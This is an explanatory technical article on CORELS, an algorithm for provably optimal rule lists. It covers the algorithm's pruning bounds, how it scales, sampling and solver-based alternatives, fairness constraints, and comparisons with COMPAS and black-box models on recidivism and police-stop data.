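Every possible rule list has a prefix that grows out of the empty one, one antecedent at a time. CORELS starts with the empty prefix and, whenever it extends a prefix, considers every antecedent not already in it. A list can therefore escape evaluation only if CORELS dropped a prefix at some point along the way. There are three reasons for which it does so:

- the lower bound shows that neither the prefix nor its extensions can score below the best list already found;
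- a rule correctly classifies less than a share λ of the cases, so deleting it would give a better list;
- another order of the same antecedents is at least as good.

None of these pruning steps can remove every optimal rule list. The best objective found so far never rises during the search, so a prefix whose lower bound was too high when CORELS dropped it would still be too high later. Deleting a rule with too little support gives a shorter list with a strictly lower objective, so the longer list was not optimal. The permutation map replaces an order only with a strictly better one, so two equally good orders can't eliminate each other.

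When the queue is empty, CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every list in the search space. This completed search is the *certificate of optimality*. It is valid for any search order, provided the program works as designed.

The queue may still contain prefixes that CORELS has already ruled out. CORELS is written in C++, whose standard queue gives no access to entries in the middle, so the program marks these prefixes in the tree and discards them when they reach the front of the queue. Only the unmarked prefixes matter for the proof.

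A user can also stop the search early by limiting the number of prefixes. CORELS then returns the best list found so far, without a certificate, but the bounds still show how far that list could be from the optimum. Suppose the search in the loan example stops just before the last step, when the best objective is 0.20 and the remaining prefixes have a bound of 0.10 and need at least one more rule. No list can score below 0.15, so the current one is at most 0.05 above the optimum. CORELS can also calculate an upper limit on the number of prefixes left to check, which gives a rough idea of its progress.

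Such a limit may affect users who did not set one, because the Python version on DagsHub allows 10,000 iterations by default. Larus-Stone and colleagues describe finding the best rule list as a hard problem that no efficient algorithm can approximate. The bounds work well on some data, but nothing guarantees that the queue will empty in a reasonable time.

*Falling Trees* (2026), a paper on a related kind of model, calls CORELS "unique in fully optimizing rule lists". More specifically, according to the 2026 survey, CORELS finds the best ordering of "a fixed, pre-mined set of binary rules". Its proof of optimality applies only to that set, the chosen λ and the training data.

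## How far does CORELS scale, and what takes over beyond that?

CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but only with a fairly short list of antecedents. With about 100 antecedents, it can finish its proof of optimality in minutes. With thousands, or with a very small λ, the proof may take more time or memory than a user has. Researchers have tried workarounds such as searching a random sample of the data, using general-purpose solvers, and looking for the best decision tree instead of the best list.

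### How long the search takes

Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on two problems. The first was to predict whether New York police found a weapon when they frisked or searched someone they had stopped in 2014. Officers found one in only about 5% of these stops, so the researchers repeated cases where a weapon was found, which brought each training set to 50,743 cases. There were 46 antecedents with one condition each, including negations such as "the reason for the stop was not a suspicious bulge".

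These are averages over ten overlapping training sets:

| λ | Total time | Time to find the best list | Rules in the best list | Longest prefix evaluated | Prefixes evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.61 s | 0.002 s | 2 | 6 | 70,000 |
| 0.01 | 70 s | 0.008 s | 3 | 11 | 7.5 million |
| 0.0025 | 1,600 s | 56 s | 6 to 10 | 16 or 17 | 150 million |

Reducing λ by a factor of 16 made the search about 2,600 times longer. It also increased memory use, as the queue's peak size grew from about 900 prefixes with the largest λ to 2.5 million with the smallest. At λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 8 milliseconds and spent the remaining 99.99% of its running time proving that no list was better. At λ = 0.0025, finding the best list took 56 seconds on average, but the time varied widely between training sets.

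The second problem uses the Florida records, with 6,217 training cases, about 122 antecedents of up to two conditions, and λ = 0.005. CORELS found the best list after about one second and had proved it optimal after about a minute. In one run, it evaluated 28 million prefixes. At the same speed, checking all 25 billion prefixes of up to five rules would take about nine hours, and checking all prefixes of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

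### What each shortcut saves

Angelino and colleagues then removed one part of the program at a time and measured how much longer the search took. They used λ = 0.005 for the Florida data and λ = 0.01 for the weapon data:

| Part removed | Florida data | Weapon data |
|---|---|---|
| None (full program) | 0.98 min | 1.1 min |
| Taking the lowest bound first | 1.1 times as long | 2.0 times |
| Minimum support | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
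| One-step lookahead | 13.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Permutation map | 8.4 times | over 68 times |
| Equivalent-points bound | over 180 times | 3.8 times |

The two entries marked "over" are for searches that did not finish. Without the equivalent-points bound, the Florida search ran for more than two hours and used about 250 GB of memory before the researchers stopped it. On three of the ten training sets, it had not even found the best list by then. On the weapon data, one search without the permutation map took more than two days, so the researchers stopped all ten early.

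The datasets probably differ because different things limit the search in each. The Florida data contain few distinct kinds of person, which suits the equivalent-points bound. With this bound, the search never went beyond five rules, which can be ordered in 120 ways. The weapon search reached prefixes of 11 rules, which can be ordered in about 40 million ways, so dropping duplicate orders saved far more work there.

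Larus-Stone and colleagues tested the map on a larger set of police stops, with 566,839 training cases. The search took 80 seconds with the map and more than four hours without it. The map also reduced memory use from 1,343 MB to 26 MB, because it takes up less space than the prefixes it keeps out of the tree and the queue.

### Why some small datasets are harder than large ones

The same laptop tests, all with λ = 0.01, show how little the number of cases says about the difficulty of a problem:

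| Dataset | Cases | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 684 | 3,206 s | 3,078 MB |
| Votes | 436 | 8.3 s | 44 MB |
| Florida records | 6,217 | 0.86 s | 2.7 MB |
| Police stops | 566,839 | 80 s | 26 MB |

The police stop dataset has more than 800 times as many cases as the breast cancer dataset, but CORELS took 40 times as long on the breast cancer data. Extra cases slow each evaluation but do not add prefixes to the search.

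CORELS's search space grows quickly with the number of antecedents. Going from 100 to 200 antecedents multiplies the number of possible three-rule lists by about eight and the number of ten-rule lists by more than 1,000. The bounds remove most of these lists, but the number left can still grow very quickly. A smaller λ also enlarges the search because it allows longer lists. On the Florida data, the search took less than a second on a laptop at λ = 0.01 and about 36 seconds at λ = 0.005.

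Angelino and colleagues also warn that CORELS may struggle to prove optimality when many relevant features are highly correlated. Suppose each antecedent in the best three-rule list has four alternatives that match almost the same cases. Choosing one of the five versions for each rule gives 125 lists with nearly the same score. CORELS can't discard a prefix just because it resembles a better one, so it may have to extend many of these lists before ruling them out. The breast cancer data may be hard for this reason, since measurements such as uniformity of cell size and uniformity of cell shape tend to rise together.

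This is the rule explosion again, one level up. A miner combines items into antecedents, and CORELS combines antecedents into lists, where order matters too. With 100 yes-or-no features, counting only "yes" values, the numbers are:

| Most conditions per antecedent | Antecedents | Possible three-rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 970,200 |
| 2 | 5,050 | about 130 billion |
| 3 | 166,750 | about 4.6 × 10^15 |

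*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* concludes that CORELS scales well to hundreds of thousands of cases but suits only data with few features.

### Limits that users set

Users usually keep the search manageable by allowing at most two conditions per antecedent and setting a minimum support. With these limits, Angelino and colleagues solved a version of the Florida problem with 189 antecedents, some of which referred to race.

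A user can also limit the number of rules. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, modified CORELS to search only lists up to a chosen length. With a limit of three rules and one condition per rule, the modified version found the best list for Higgs, a physics dataset with 11 million cases and 531 features. There are about 149 million ordered selections of three features, which is a large but manageable number. The proof that this list is the best does not cover longer lists, so a four-rule list might score better.

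The Python package's default limit of 10,000 iterations can also end the search early. Pycorels' documentation page *CorelsClassifier* describes this limit as the maximum number of rule lists to search before exiting. (The page gives the default as 1,000, but the code uses 10,000.) At λ = 0.01, the package's default, the weapon search evaluated 7.5 million prefixes and queued 210,000. Whichever of these the program counts, the search would exceed the limit, and CORELS would return a list without a certificate of optimality.

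A user may not notice that a search has reached its limit, because the Python code in Pycorels' *Source code for corels.corels* warns only about a λ that is too small or too large for the data. An example in the Pycorels documentation raises the limit to one million for the Florida data and allows three conditions per antecedent, while an example on the package's front page, *Pycorels*, uses the same data with a limit of 10,000. Raising the limit until the list stops changing is a sensible check, but it doesn't prove that the list is optimal.

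A short running time can also mean that CORELS stopped before proving its rule list optimal. The CORELS model that Karabulut and colleagues built for Spambase took about 21 minutes and used 275,003 itemsets. Adding a second rule to every possible first rule would give about 76 billion prefixes, which would take 27 hours to evaluate at the 1.3 microseconds per prefix that Angelino and colleagues measured. Unless the bounds ruled out nearly all the first rules, the search must have stopped before it had a proof.

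### SamRule: searching a sample of the cases

Pellegrina and Vandin's program, SamRule, draws a random sample of the cases and runs CORELS on it. A list that is best on the sample may not be best on all the data, so the sample must be large enough to keep the difference small. The user chooses the acceptable difference with two numbers, ε and θ, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it with a third, δ. If R* is the lowest objective on the full data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SamRule's list satisfies

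R(SamRule's list) ≤ R* + ε × max(R*, θ).

The list's objective can exceed the best one, R*, by at most ε times the larger of R* and θ. Without θ, the sample would have to be enormous when the best list is nearly perfect, because the allowed difference, εR*, would be tiny.

The required sample size depends on how many different patterns of predictions the lists can produce. If there are many, one of the lists is likely to fit the sample well by luck. Pellegrina and Vandin measure this with the *VC-dimension*, the largest number of cases for which a class of models can reproduce every possible labelling. For lists of at most k rules with at most z conditions each, chosen from d yes-or-no features, they prove that the VC-dimension is at most

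kz × log₂(2ed/z) + 2,

where e is about 2.718. For Adult, the census dataset, they used 175 features and lists of up to four rules with one condition each. The bound is then 41, so these lists can't match every labelling of 42 people, let alone of thousands.

The sample size m is the smallest number that satisfies

√(3θL/m) + √(2(θ + √(3θL/m))(ω + L)/m) + 2(ω + L)/m ≤ εθ,

where L = ln(2/δ) and ω is the VC-dimension bound with a natural logarithm in place of log₂. The first term allows for the chance that the truly best list does unusually badly on the sample. The other two allow for the chance that another list does unusually well.

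The sample size m grows roughly in proportion to (ω + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²θ). Doubling the number of features in Adult adds only about 8% to the sample, while halving ε multiplies it by three to four. The formula does not include the size of the full dataset, so SamRule needs no larger a sample for a billion cases than for a million.

With ε = 0.5, θ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample of about 32,500 cases for Adult, but the original Adult data in this experiment have only 32,561 cases. To obtain larger datasets, Pellegrina and Vandin copied every case 100 or 200 times in six of their eight datasets. Copying does not change which list is best, but it makes each evaluation in CORELS slower, while SamRule's sample stays the same size.

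SamRule was reportedly up to 100 times faster than CORELS. Much of that advantage on the six enlarged datasets comes from copying the data, and SamRule would gain almost nothing on the original Adult data at these settings. The stronger evidence comes from Higgs and Susy, which have 11 million and 5 million real cases. At the same settings, SamRule took less than 18 minutes on every dataset. RIPPER had not finished on Higgs after 12 hours and used more than 400 GB of memory.

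The guarantee is also weak at ε = 0.5. The best objective on Adult is 0.176, so the guarantee allows anything up to 0.264. About 24% of the people in Adult have a high income, so a list with no rules that always predicts a low income would meet it. With ε = 0.25, the limit falls to 0.22, but the sample grows to about 108,000 cases, over three times the size of the original data.

SamRule did much better in practice than it guarantees. In ten runs on Adult, it returned either the best list or one of two close variants, which scored 0.1763 and 0.1775 (lower is better). Scalable Bayesian rule lists (SBRL), a faster method that samples possible lists at random, scored 0.238. SBRL matched or almost matched SamRule on four datasets, but its objective was up to 30% higher on others.

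Sampling reduces the number of cases, but SamRule still has to search all the rule lists that the features allow, and the size of that search is the main obstacle for CORELS. SamRule would therefore not help with the breast cancer data, which has only 684 cases. It is most useful for data with millions of cases, relatively few features and a low limit on the number of rules.

### Integer programming and SAT

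Another option is to write the task as equations or logical statements and give it to a general-purpose solver. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Rudin and Ertekin did this in 2018 with integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. One program mines candidate rules, and a second chooses and orders them. CORELS takes some of its bounds from this work, including minimum support. Angelino and colleagues say that integer-programming solvers generally can't match the speed of CORELS. However, a user can often add a new requirement to an integer program as one more equation, while in CORELS it may invalidate some of the proofs.

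In 2021, Yu and colleagues built rule lists with SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical statements, and MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many of the statements as possible. Their method needs no mined antecedents. The solver assigns a condition, a class or nothing to each of a fixed number of positions. A class ends the current rule, and the next position starts a new one. For example, "if income is high, predict yes; otherwise, predict no" takes three positions, one for the condition and two for the classes. The best three-rule list for the loan data takes ten, with six conditions and four classes.

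In the version that balances errors against size, each condition adds a penalty, so a rule with two conditions gets a larger penalty than a rule with one. The best list by this measure may therefore differ from the best list in CORELS.

The solver also tracks every case at every position, with one variable for whether the case is still unclassified and another for whether it satisfies the current rule so far. For the 6,217 Florida cases and ten positions, that is about 124,000 variables. This method avoids the long list of antecedents, but the problem grows with the number of cases. Pellegrina and Vandin judge that none of these exact methods scales to large datasets.

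*Column generation* starts with a few rules, finds the best model they allow, and then looks for a new rule that would improve it. This avoids mining every rule and giving them all to the solver at once. Researchers have used it mainly for unordered rule sets and for models that add up weighted rules. Finding the best new rule is NP-hard, so a 2025 method by Röber and colleagues uses a quick decision-tree search instead, which makes column generation practical for large datasets.

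### Adding a fairness limit

FairCORELS is a version of CORELS that searches for the best rule list among those that meet a fairness limit, such as a maximum difference between two groups' approval rates. Angelino and colleagues note that anyone who adds such a constraint to CORELS has to revise its bounds.

A fairness limit only removes lists from consideration and can't improve any list's score. Some of the bounds therefore still hold, namely the lower bound, the one-step lookahead and the equivalent-points bound, as long as the best objective so far comes from a list that meets the limit.

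The permutation bound no longer holds under a fairness limit. In the loan data, CORELS keeps "debt high, job casual: no" ahead of "income high: yes" and discards the reverse order, which wrongly approves case 5. But if case 5 belongs to the group with fewer approvals, the reverse order might be the only one that meets the fairness limit. A program that still discards it may miss the best fair list, so its result is no longer proven optimal.

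The minimum support bound fails for a similar reason. Deleting a rule that covers very few people reduces the penalty more than it increases the error, but the shorter list might break the fairness limit. In tests on the Florida and weapon data, removing this bound made little difference, but removing the permutation map made the search many times slower. Proving which fair list is best can therefore take much longer than it would without the fairness limit.

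### Optimal decision trees

Much of the recent work on exact search concerns decision trees. Each split tests a single feature, so there is no need to mine antecedents first, and the proof of optimality does not depend on which ones were mined. However, a tree may need more lines than a list, as it does for the loan data.

Trees also allow a program to reuse its work. Once a tree has split the applicants by income, the best way to split those with a high income does not depend on how the others are split. GOSDT (2020) and related programs solve each such group once, store the result and reuse it whenever other splits lead to the same group. For example, the group with high income and low debt contains the same three applicants whether the tree splits first by income or by debt. The permutation map in CORELS uses a similar idea.

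*Branches* (2025), by Chaouki and colleagues, organises the search as a graph. For each group of cases, it chooses one feature to split on and then solves both halves. It minimises the error plus a penalty for each leaf, much like CORELS's objective. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* notes that this search is feasible only if there are not too many features. Numeric attributes make the search harder because every possible cut-off becomes another yes-or-no feature.

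If the exact search takes too long, a user can combine it with a greedy one. SPLIT (2025) searches exactly at the top of the tree and splits greedily near the leaves, which gives nearly optimal trees in much less time. Greedy methods may lose little accuracy anyway. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites several studies in which optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones on new data by a few percentage points. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, however, a version of Branches and two greedy methods were within 0.6 points of one another on average across 15 datasets. These trees could pass difficult cases to a black box, which may have hidden some of the difference.

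CORELS is still one of the few methods that find provably optimal rule lists. The SAT method of Yu and colleagues also does this, by its own measure of optimality, so CORELS is not quite as unique as *Falling Trees* suggests.

Restricting a search to rule lists does not always make it faster. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) compares a program that finds large numbers of nearly optimal trees with a version designed to find every nearly optimal rule list. The tree version was often faster, sometimes by a factor of 100. On three datasets (Bike, Churn and Covertype), no rule list within the depth limit of five came within 10% of the objective of a greedily built tree. For data like these, even a provably optimal short list would be a worse model than an ordinary tree.

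## Do CORELS rule lists match black-box models?

CORELS can prove that no other rule list in its search space has a lower objective, but not that a rule list is the right kind of model. To find out how much accuracy is lost by using a short list, Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS and several standard learning methods. They tested the models on predicting reoffending in Florida and predicting which police searches in New York would turn up a weapon.

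### Reoffending in Broward County

ProPublica's file covers 7,214 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues kept the 6,907 records without missing data. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years, as 46% of these people did. The researchers described each person with 13 yes-or-no features covering age, sex and past offences. They set λ to 0.005 and used ten-fold cross-validation, so each test set had about 690 people.

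COMPAS uses a questionnaire with more than 130 questions and gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Like ProPublica, the researchers treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. On average, CORELS predicted correctly for 66.5% of the people in the test sets and COMPAS for 66.0%. This difference, three or four people per test set, is smaller than the standard deviation of each method's accuracy between test sets, which was nearly two percentage points.

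Angelino and colleagues also tested logistic regression, support vector machines, AdaBoost, random forests and four algorithms that learn trees or rules. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. These methods are a stricter test for CORELS than COMPAS is, because they were trained on the same records as CORELS, whereas COMPAS was a finished product.

In seven of the ten rounds, the CORELS list predicted reoffending for the same three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The other three lists had a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. (The paper's opening example gives the second age range as 21 to 23, but the experiment used the ranges 21–22 and 23–25.)

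An even simpler model did about as well. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found the same list in every round:

- if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

The accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

### Error rates by race

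ProPublica's main evidence of bias was the *false-positive rate*, the share of people predicted to reoffend among those who did not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that this rate for COMPAS was 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, missing more than 40% of those who reoffended, compared with less than 30% for Black defendants.

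CORELS showed a similar pattern, although its features did not include race. When the researchers added race in a separate test, none of the optimal lists used it. They suggest the difference comes from age and criminal history. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A rule about prior offences therefore flags more Black defendants, including many who do not reoffend.

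This explains how the gap can arise without race as an input, but it does not show that either model is fair. A criminal record also depends on where police patrol and whom they arrest. The company behind COMPAS defended it with a different measure, the share of flagged people who reoffended. In ProPublica's file, this share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, a much smaller gap. Barenstein cites theoretical work showing that a score cannot meet several popular fairness criteria at once.

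### Weapons in police stops

For the second problem, Angelino and colleagues used New York police records from 2008 to 2012. They selected 325,800 stops in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon and frisked or searched the person. Officers found a weapon in only 3.3% of these stops.

With so few weapons, a model that always predicts "no" is right 96.7% of the time. CORELS would be unlikely to add a rule, because at λ = 0.01 a rule must correctly classify at least 1% of all cases, which for a rule that predicts "yes" is about 30% of the weapon cases. The researchers therefore repeated the weapon cases in the training data until they made up half of it. Each one then appeared about 29 times, so missing a weapon counted as much as 29 needless searches. The test sets kept the original proportions.

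Goel and colleagues had already proposed a simple scoring rule for such stops. They started with a regression model with 7,705 variables, cut these to 98 and kept the three with the largest coefficients. An officer adds three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights or sounds of criminal activity, and searches the person if the total reaches a threshold.

One of the CORELS lists was just as short:

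- if the officer saw a suspicious object, predict a weapon;
- otherwise, if the stop took place on transit authority property, predict a weapon;
- otherwise, predict no weapon.

All the CORELS lists found at least 40% of the weapons on average, and some found more than half, while selecting well under 25% of the stops. With a threshold of one point, the scoring rule found about as many weapons as the best CORELS list but selected more than 30% of the stops. With a higher threshold, it found less than 25% of the weapons.

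CORELS offered an intermediate option that the scoring rule lacked. This is partly because the scoring rule uses small whole numbers, which allow only a few different totals, and finer weights might have closed the gap. The comparison also did not cover Goel and colleagues' aim of reducing racial disparities or their version with a separate threshold for each precinct.

On the smaller set of stops from 2014, logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost found the most weapons but also had the most false alarms. CORELS found a moderate share of the weapons with relatively few false alarms. Which result is better depends on how many needless searches a city will accept to find one more weapon. Both datasets include only people whom officers chose to search, so they cannot show how well the lists would work for everyone else.

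### The argument against black boxes

Rudin uses the Florida result to argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. The claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin argues that after careful preparation of such data, complex models often have no significant advantage over simple ones.

Part of the argument is theoretical. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This does not guarantee that one exists, and Rudin concedes that finding one may be hard.

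Rudin also argues that people make more mistakes when they use complex models. If clerks enter 1% of answers incorrectly, a form with 130 questions has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. For a model that needs three facts, the chance is 3%.

Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

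COMPAS is an awkward example for this argument because Rudin classifies it as a model that a company keeps secret, rather than one too complicated to understand. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The match between CORELS and COMPAS is therefore evidence against the need for secret models. The evidence against the need for complicated ones comes from the random forests and AdaBoost models that did no better than CORELS.

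### Was the Florida test too easy?

Every learning method in the Florida experiment had the same few facts about each person. These facts distinguish at most 200 kinds of people, so a random forest had few subtle patterns to find. The methods may all have been close to the best accuracy possible with such data.

A study with more data gives a better test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, a team that included Rudin, used more detailed criminal histories from 1,956 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who reoffended than to a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for any new charge within two years that led to a conviction:

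| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| CART (a single decision tree) | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM (a short table of points) | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – |

The explainable boosting machine adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and shows each one as a graph. It slightly beat the black-box models in Florida and came close to them in Kentucky. XGBoost, a black-box model, beat every interpretable model on all 12 Kentucky tasks, which covered six kinds of crime over two periods, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

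The study did not include CORELS. The tested model closest to CORELS in length is RiskSLIM, which trailed XGBoost by 2.7 to 6.9 points in Kentucky. The RiskSLIM model in the table gives one point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests, so it can produce only four different scores. Giving many people the same score lowers a model's AUC, and this also affects a yes-or-no rule list, which has only two possible outputs.

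These results support Rudin's claim if "interpretable" includes models with dozens of graphs. They give much less support to the idea that four lines are enough. The proposed rule also lacks a threshold for how close two models must be to count as equal. It would ban XGBoost for the task in the table if a difference of 0.8 points is acceptable, and allow it otherwise.

*Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) reached a less favourable conclusion with parole data from Georgia. It found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, and no model was best on all three.

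### Errors in the ProPublica data

Barenstein found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year file. The journalists collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so they could follow people for two full years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. They correctly left out people with later scores who had not reoffended, but kept those who had. This added 998 reoffenders who should not have been in the file:

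| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "no" | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 61% | 52% |

The false-positive rates for Black and white defendants are the same in both files, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. But the correction makes COMPAS look much less useful, because its lead over a model that always predicts "no" falls from 10.5 points to 2.

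Angelino and colleagues drew their records from the uncorrected file, and the error could change the rules CORELS learns. If the extra reoffenders are spread evenly across all groups, a group with a reoffending rate of 55% in ProPublica's file would have a true rate of about 46%, and CORELS would predict "no" for it instead of "yes".

The outcome, a new charge, is also an imperfect measure of new crime, since some crimes never lead to a charge and some charges are mistaken. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that datasets like this one can contain many measurement biases and errors and are poorly suited to benchmarking. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their concerns and adds that the COMPAS data have no reliable ground truth. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), some researchers advise against using the data to demonstrate new fairness methods.

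Every method faced the same errors, but this only partly makes the comparison fair, because random errors in the outcome limit how accurate any model can appear and can hide real differences between models. The Kentucky results are stronger evidence because they come from separate records.

### Probabilities and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy at a single cut-off leaves out much of the information in a risk score. COMPAS ranks people on ten levels, and a judge may want to treat a score of 5 differently from a score of 10, but the comparison with CORELS reduced the ten levels to two.

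A judge may also want a model whose probabilities are *calibrated*, so that, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to reoffend. CORELS does not estimate probabilities. A user can calculate the reoffending rate among the training cases that each rule captures, but a list with three rules and a default gives only four different values.

Calibration can also differ between models that rank people about equally well. Wang and colleagues checked calibration by race and sex in Kentucky. For reoffending of any kind, both RiskSLIM and the explainable boosting machine were roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants. For violent crime, RiskSLIM remained roughly calibrated but the explainable boosting machine did not, despite its higher AUC.

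Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two models each make 340 errors among 1,000 defendants. One wrongly flags 200 people and misses 140 reoffenders, while the other wrongly flags 140 and misses 200. If a false alarm counts twice as much as a miss, the first model's weighted error total is 540 and the second's is 480. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that CORELS ignores such weights. Repeating cases, as they did for the weapon searches, is a simple way to include them, but the user has to decide how much each kind of mistake should count.

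### Newer models and other tables

In recent comparisons, the gap between simple and complex models depends heavily on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, on seven tables. XGBoost beat a single decision tree on all seven, averaging 0.83 to the tree's 0.76. On one table the scores were 0.750 and 0.735, a difference few users would notice, but on another they were 0.638 and 0.448. The decision tree is the closest relative of a rule list in this comparison, so a short list would probably also do badly on data like the second table. Short lists did badly on three of the datasets in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, where none came close to an ordinary tree.

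The strongest competitors now include *tabular foundation models*, neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), one such model, TabICL, averaged 83.3% accuracy on 55 two-class tables. A modified version that shows how much weight each past case has in a prediction averaged 82.9%, a very small loss. However, a list of weighted past cases is a different kind of explanation from a rule that a person can apply by hand.

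In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared seven interpretable classifiers, including the optimal-tree program GOSDT, with one another on 79 tables. No method was consistently best, and a table's properties did not reliably predict which one would do well on it. A user therefore has to try several methods, and a good result for CORELS on one table is little evidence that it will do well on another.

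Rudin objects that benchmarks like these compare algorithms on a fixed dataset, while real projects improve the data as they go. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. This is a good reason to start with a simple model, but a team could still train a black box on the improved data afterwards.

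### What the certificate covers

The certificate of optimality plays no part in any of these comparisons. For the Florida data, it proves that no list built from the roughly 122 antecedents has a lower sum of training error and 0.005 per rule. Changing any of these inputs requires a new search:

- **Antecedents:** a list with a three-condition rule might score better, but the search allowed only two conditions.
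- **Intervals:** the search could not consider a rule for people aged 21 to 24, because the age ranges were 21–22 and 23–25.
- **Penalty:** at λ = 0.02, the best list has one rule instead of three or four.
- **Training data:** for the weapon searches, the proof applies to the data with repeated cases, not to the original stops.

The certificate does not show that a list will be accurate for new people. In the Florida experiment, average training accuracy exceeded average test accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which suggests that the short lists did not overfit. But the test cases came from the same county and the same two years. Wang and colleagues found that a model's performance can drop more when it is used in another place. The RiskSLIM model for general reoffending had an AUC of 0.704 in Kentucky but 0.568 in Broward County, where a model trained on local data reached 0.622.

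The CORELS objective does not include fairness, so the best list can have very different error rates for different groups. To limit the difference, a user has to add a fairness requirement to the search, as FairCORELS does.

The rules also do not describe causes. The transit rule reflects the fact that searches on transit property found weapons more often, perhaps because officers there searched people for different reasons. More searches there would not necessarily find weapons at the same rate. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS models should not be used to make policy, both for this reason and because they leave out the costs of errors and of gathering information.

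The certificate helps the user find out why a list performs badly. With a greedy method such as CBA, the cause could be the search or the limits on the model. If a CORELS list with a certificate has a high training error, a better search will not help, and the user has to change the antecedents, lower λ or choose another kind of model.

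## Are these models transparent to the people who use them?

A model can be transparent in three ways. A person may be able to read all of it, trace how it reached a particular prediction, or use it correctly. A model can be transparent in one of these ways but not another. For example, a loan officer could find the rule that led to an applicant's refusal even if the full list is too long to read. The officer could also read all of a short list and still misjudge what would reverse the refusal.

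### Reading the whole model

The CORELS lists for Florida have four or five lines, so anyone can read them. CBA's lists are much longer, and half of those from the 1998 experiment had more than 45 rules. Liu, whose MOSS method looks for stable rules, considers a set manageable if it has up to about 20 rules, few enough to audit by hand for bias.

Such limits are rules of thumb, and the evidence on how length affects understanding is mixed. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* describes three experiments on how complexity affects people's use of rule sets. It cites two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and an experiment on house prices in which people found it harder to predict a model's output when the explanation was longer.

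### Tracing one prediction

Case 6 in the loan table has a low income, low debt and a steady job. Under CBA's five-rule list, the trace looks like this:

| Rule | Does it fit case 6? |
|---|---|
| income high, debt low: yes | no, income is low |
| income low, debt high: no | no, debt is low |
| income high, job steady: yes | no, income is low |
| income low, job casual: no | no, the job is steady |
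| debt low, job steady: yes | yes |

Angelino and colleagues call rule lists interpretable because "the rules provide a reason for each prediction". But the fifth rule applies only when the first four do not, and this is part of its full condition. The first rule already approves applicants with a high income and low debt, so the fifth captures only those with a low income, low debt and a steady job. Read literally, the fifth rule makes a low income part of the reason for approval, which is misleading because the first rule would have approved the same applicant with a high income.

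The tenth rule in a list applies only when the first nine fail, though the rule itself doesn't say so. A rule with two conditions can fail in three ways (the first condition is false, the second is, or both are), so nine such rules with no attributes in common can all fail in 3^9 = 19,683 ways. A loan officer can still check one applicant against nine rules, but would find it hard to describe which applicants the tenth rule covers.

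### Which facts are enough?

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if no fact can be left out. For case 6, low debt and a steady job are a minimal sufficient reason. The first rule approves such an applicant if income is high, and the fifth does if income is low, so the explanation doesn't need to include income.

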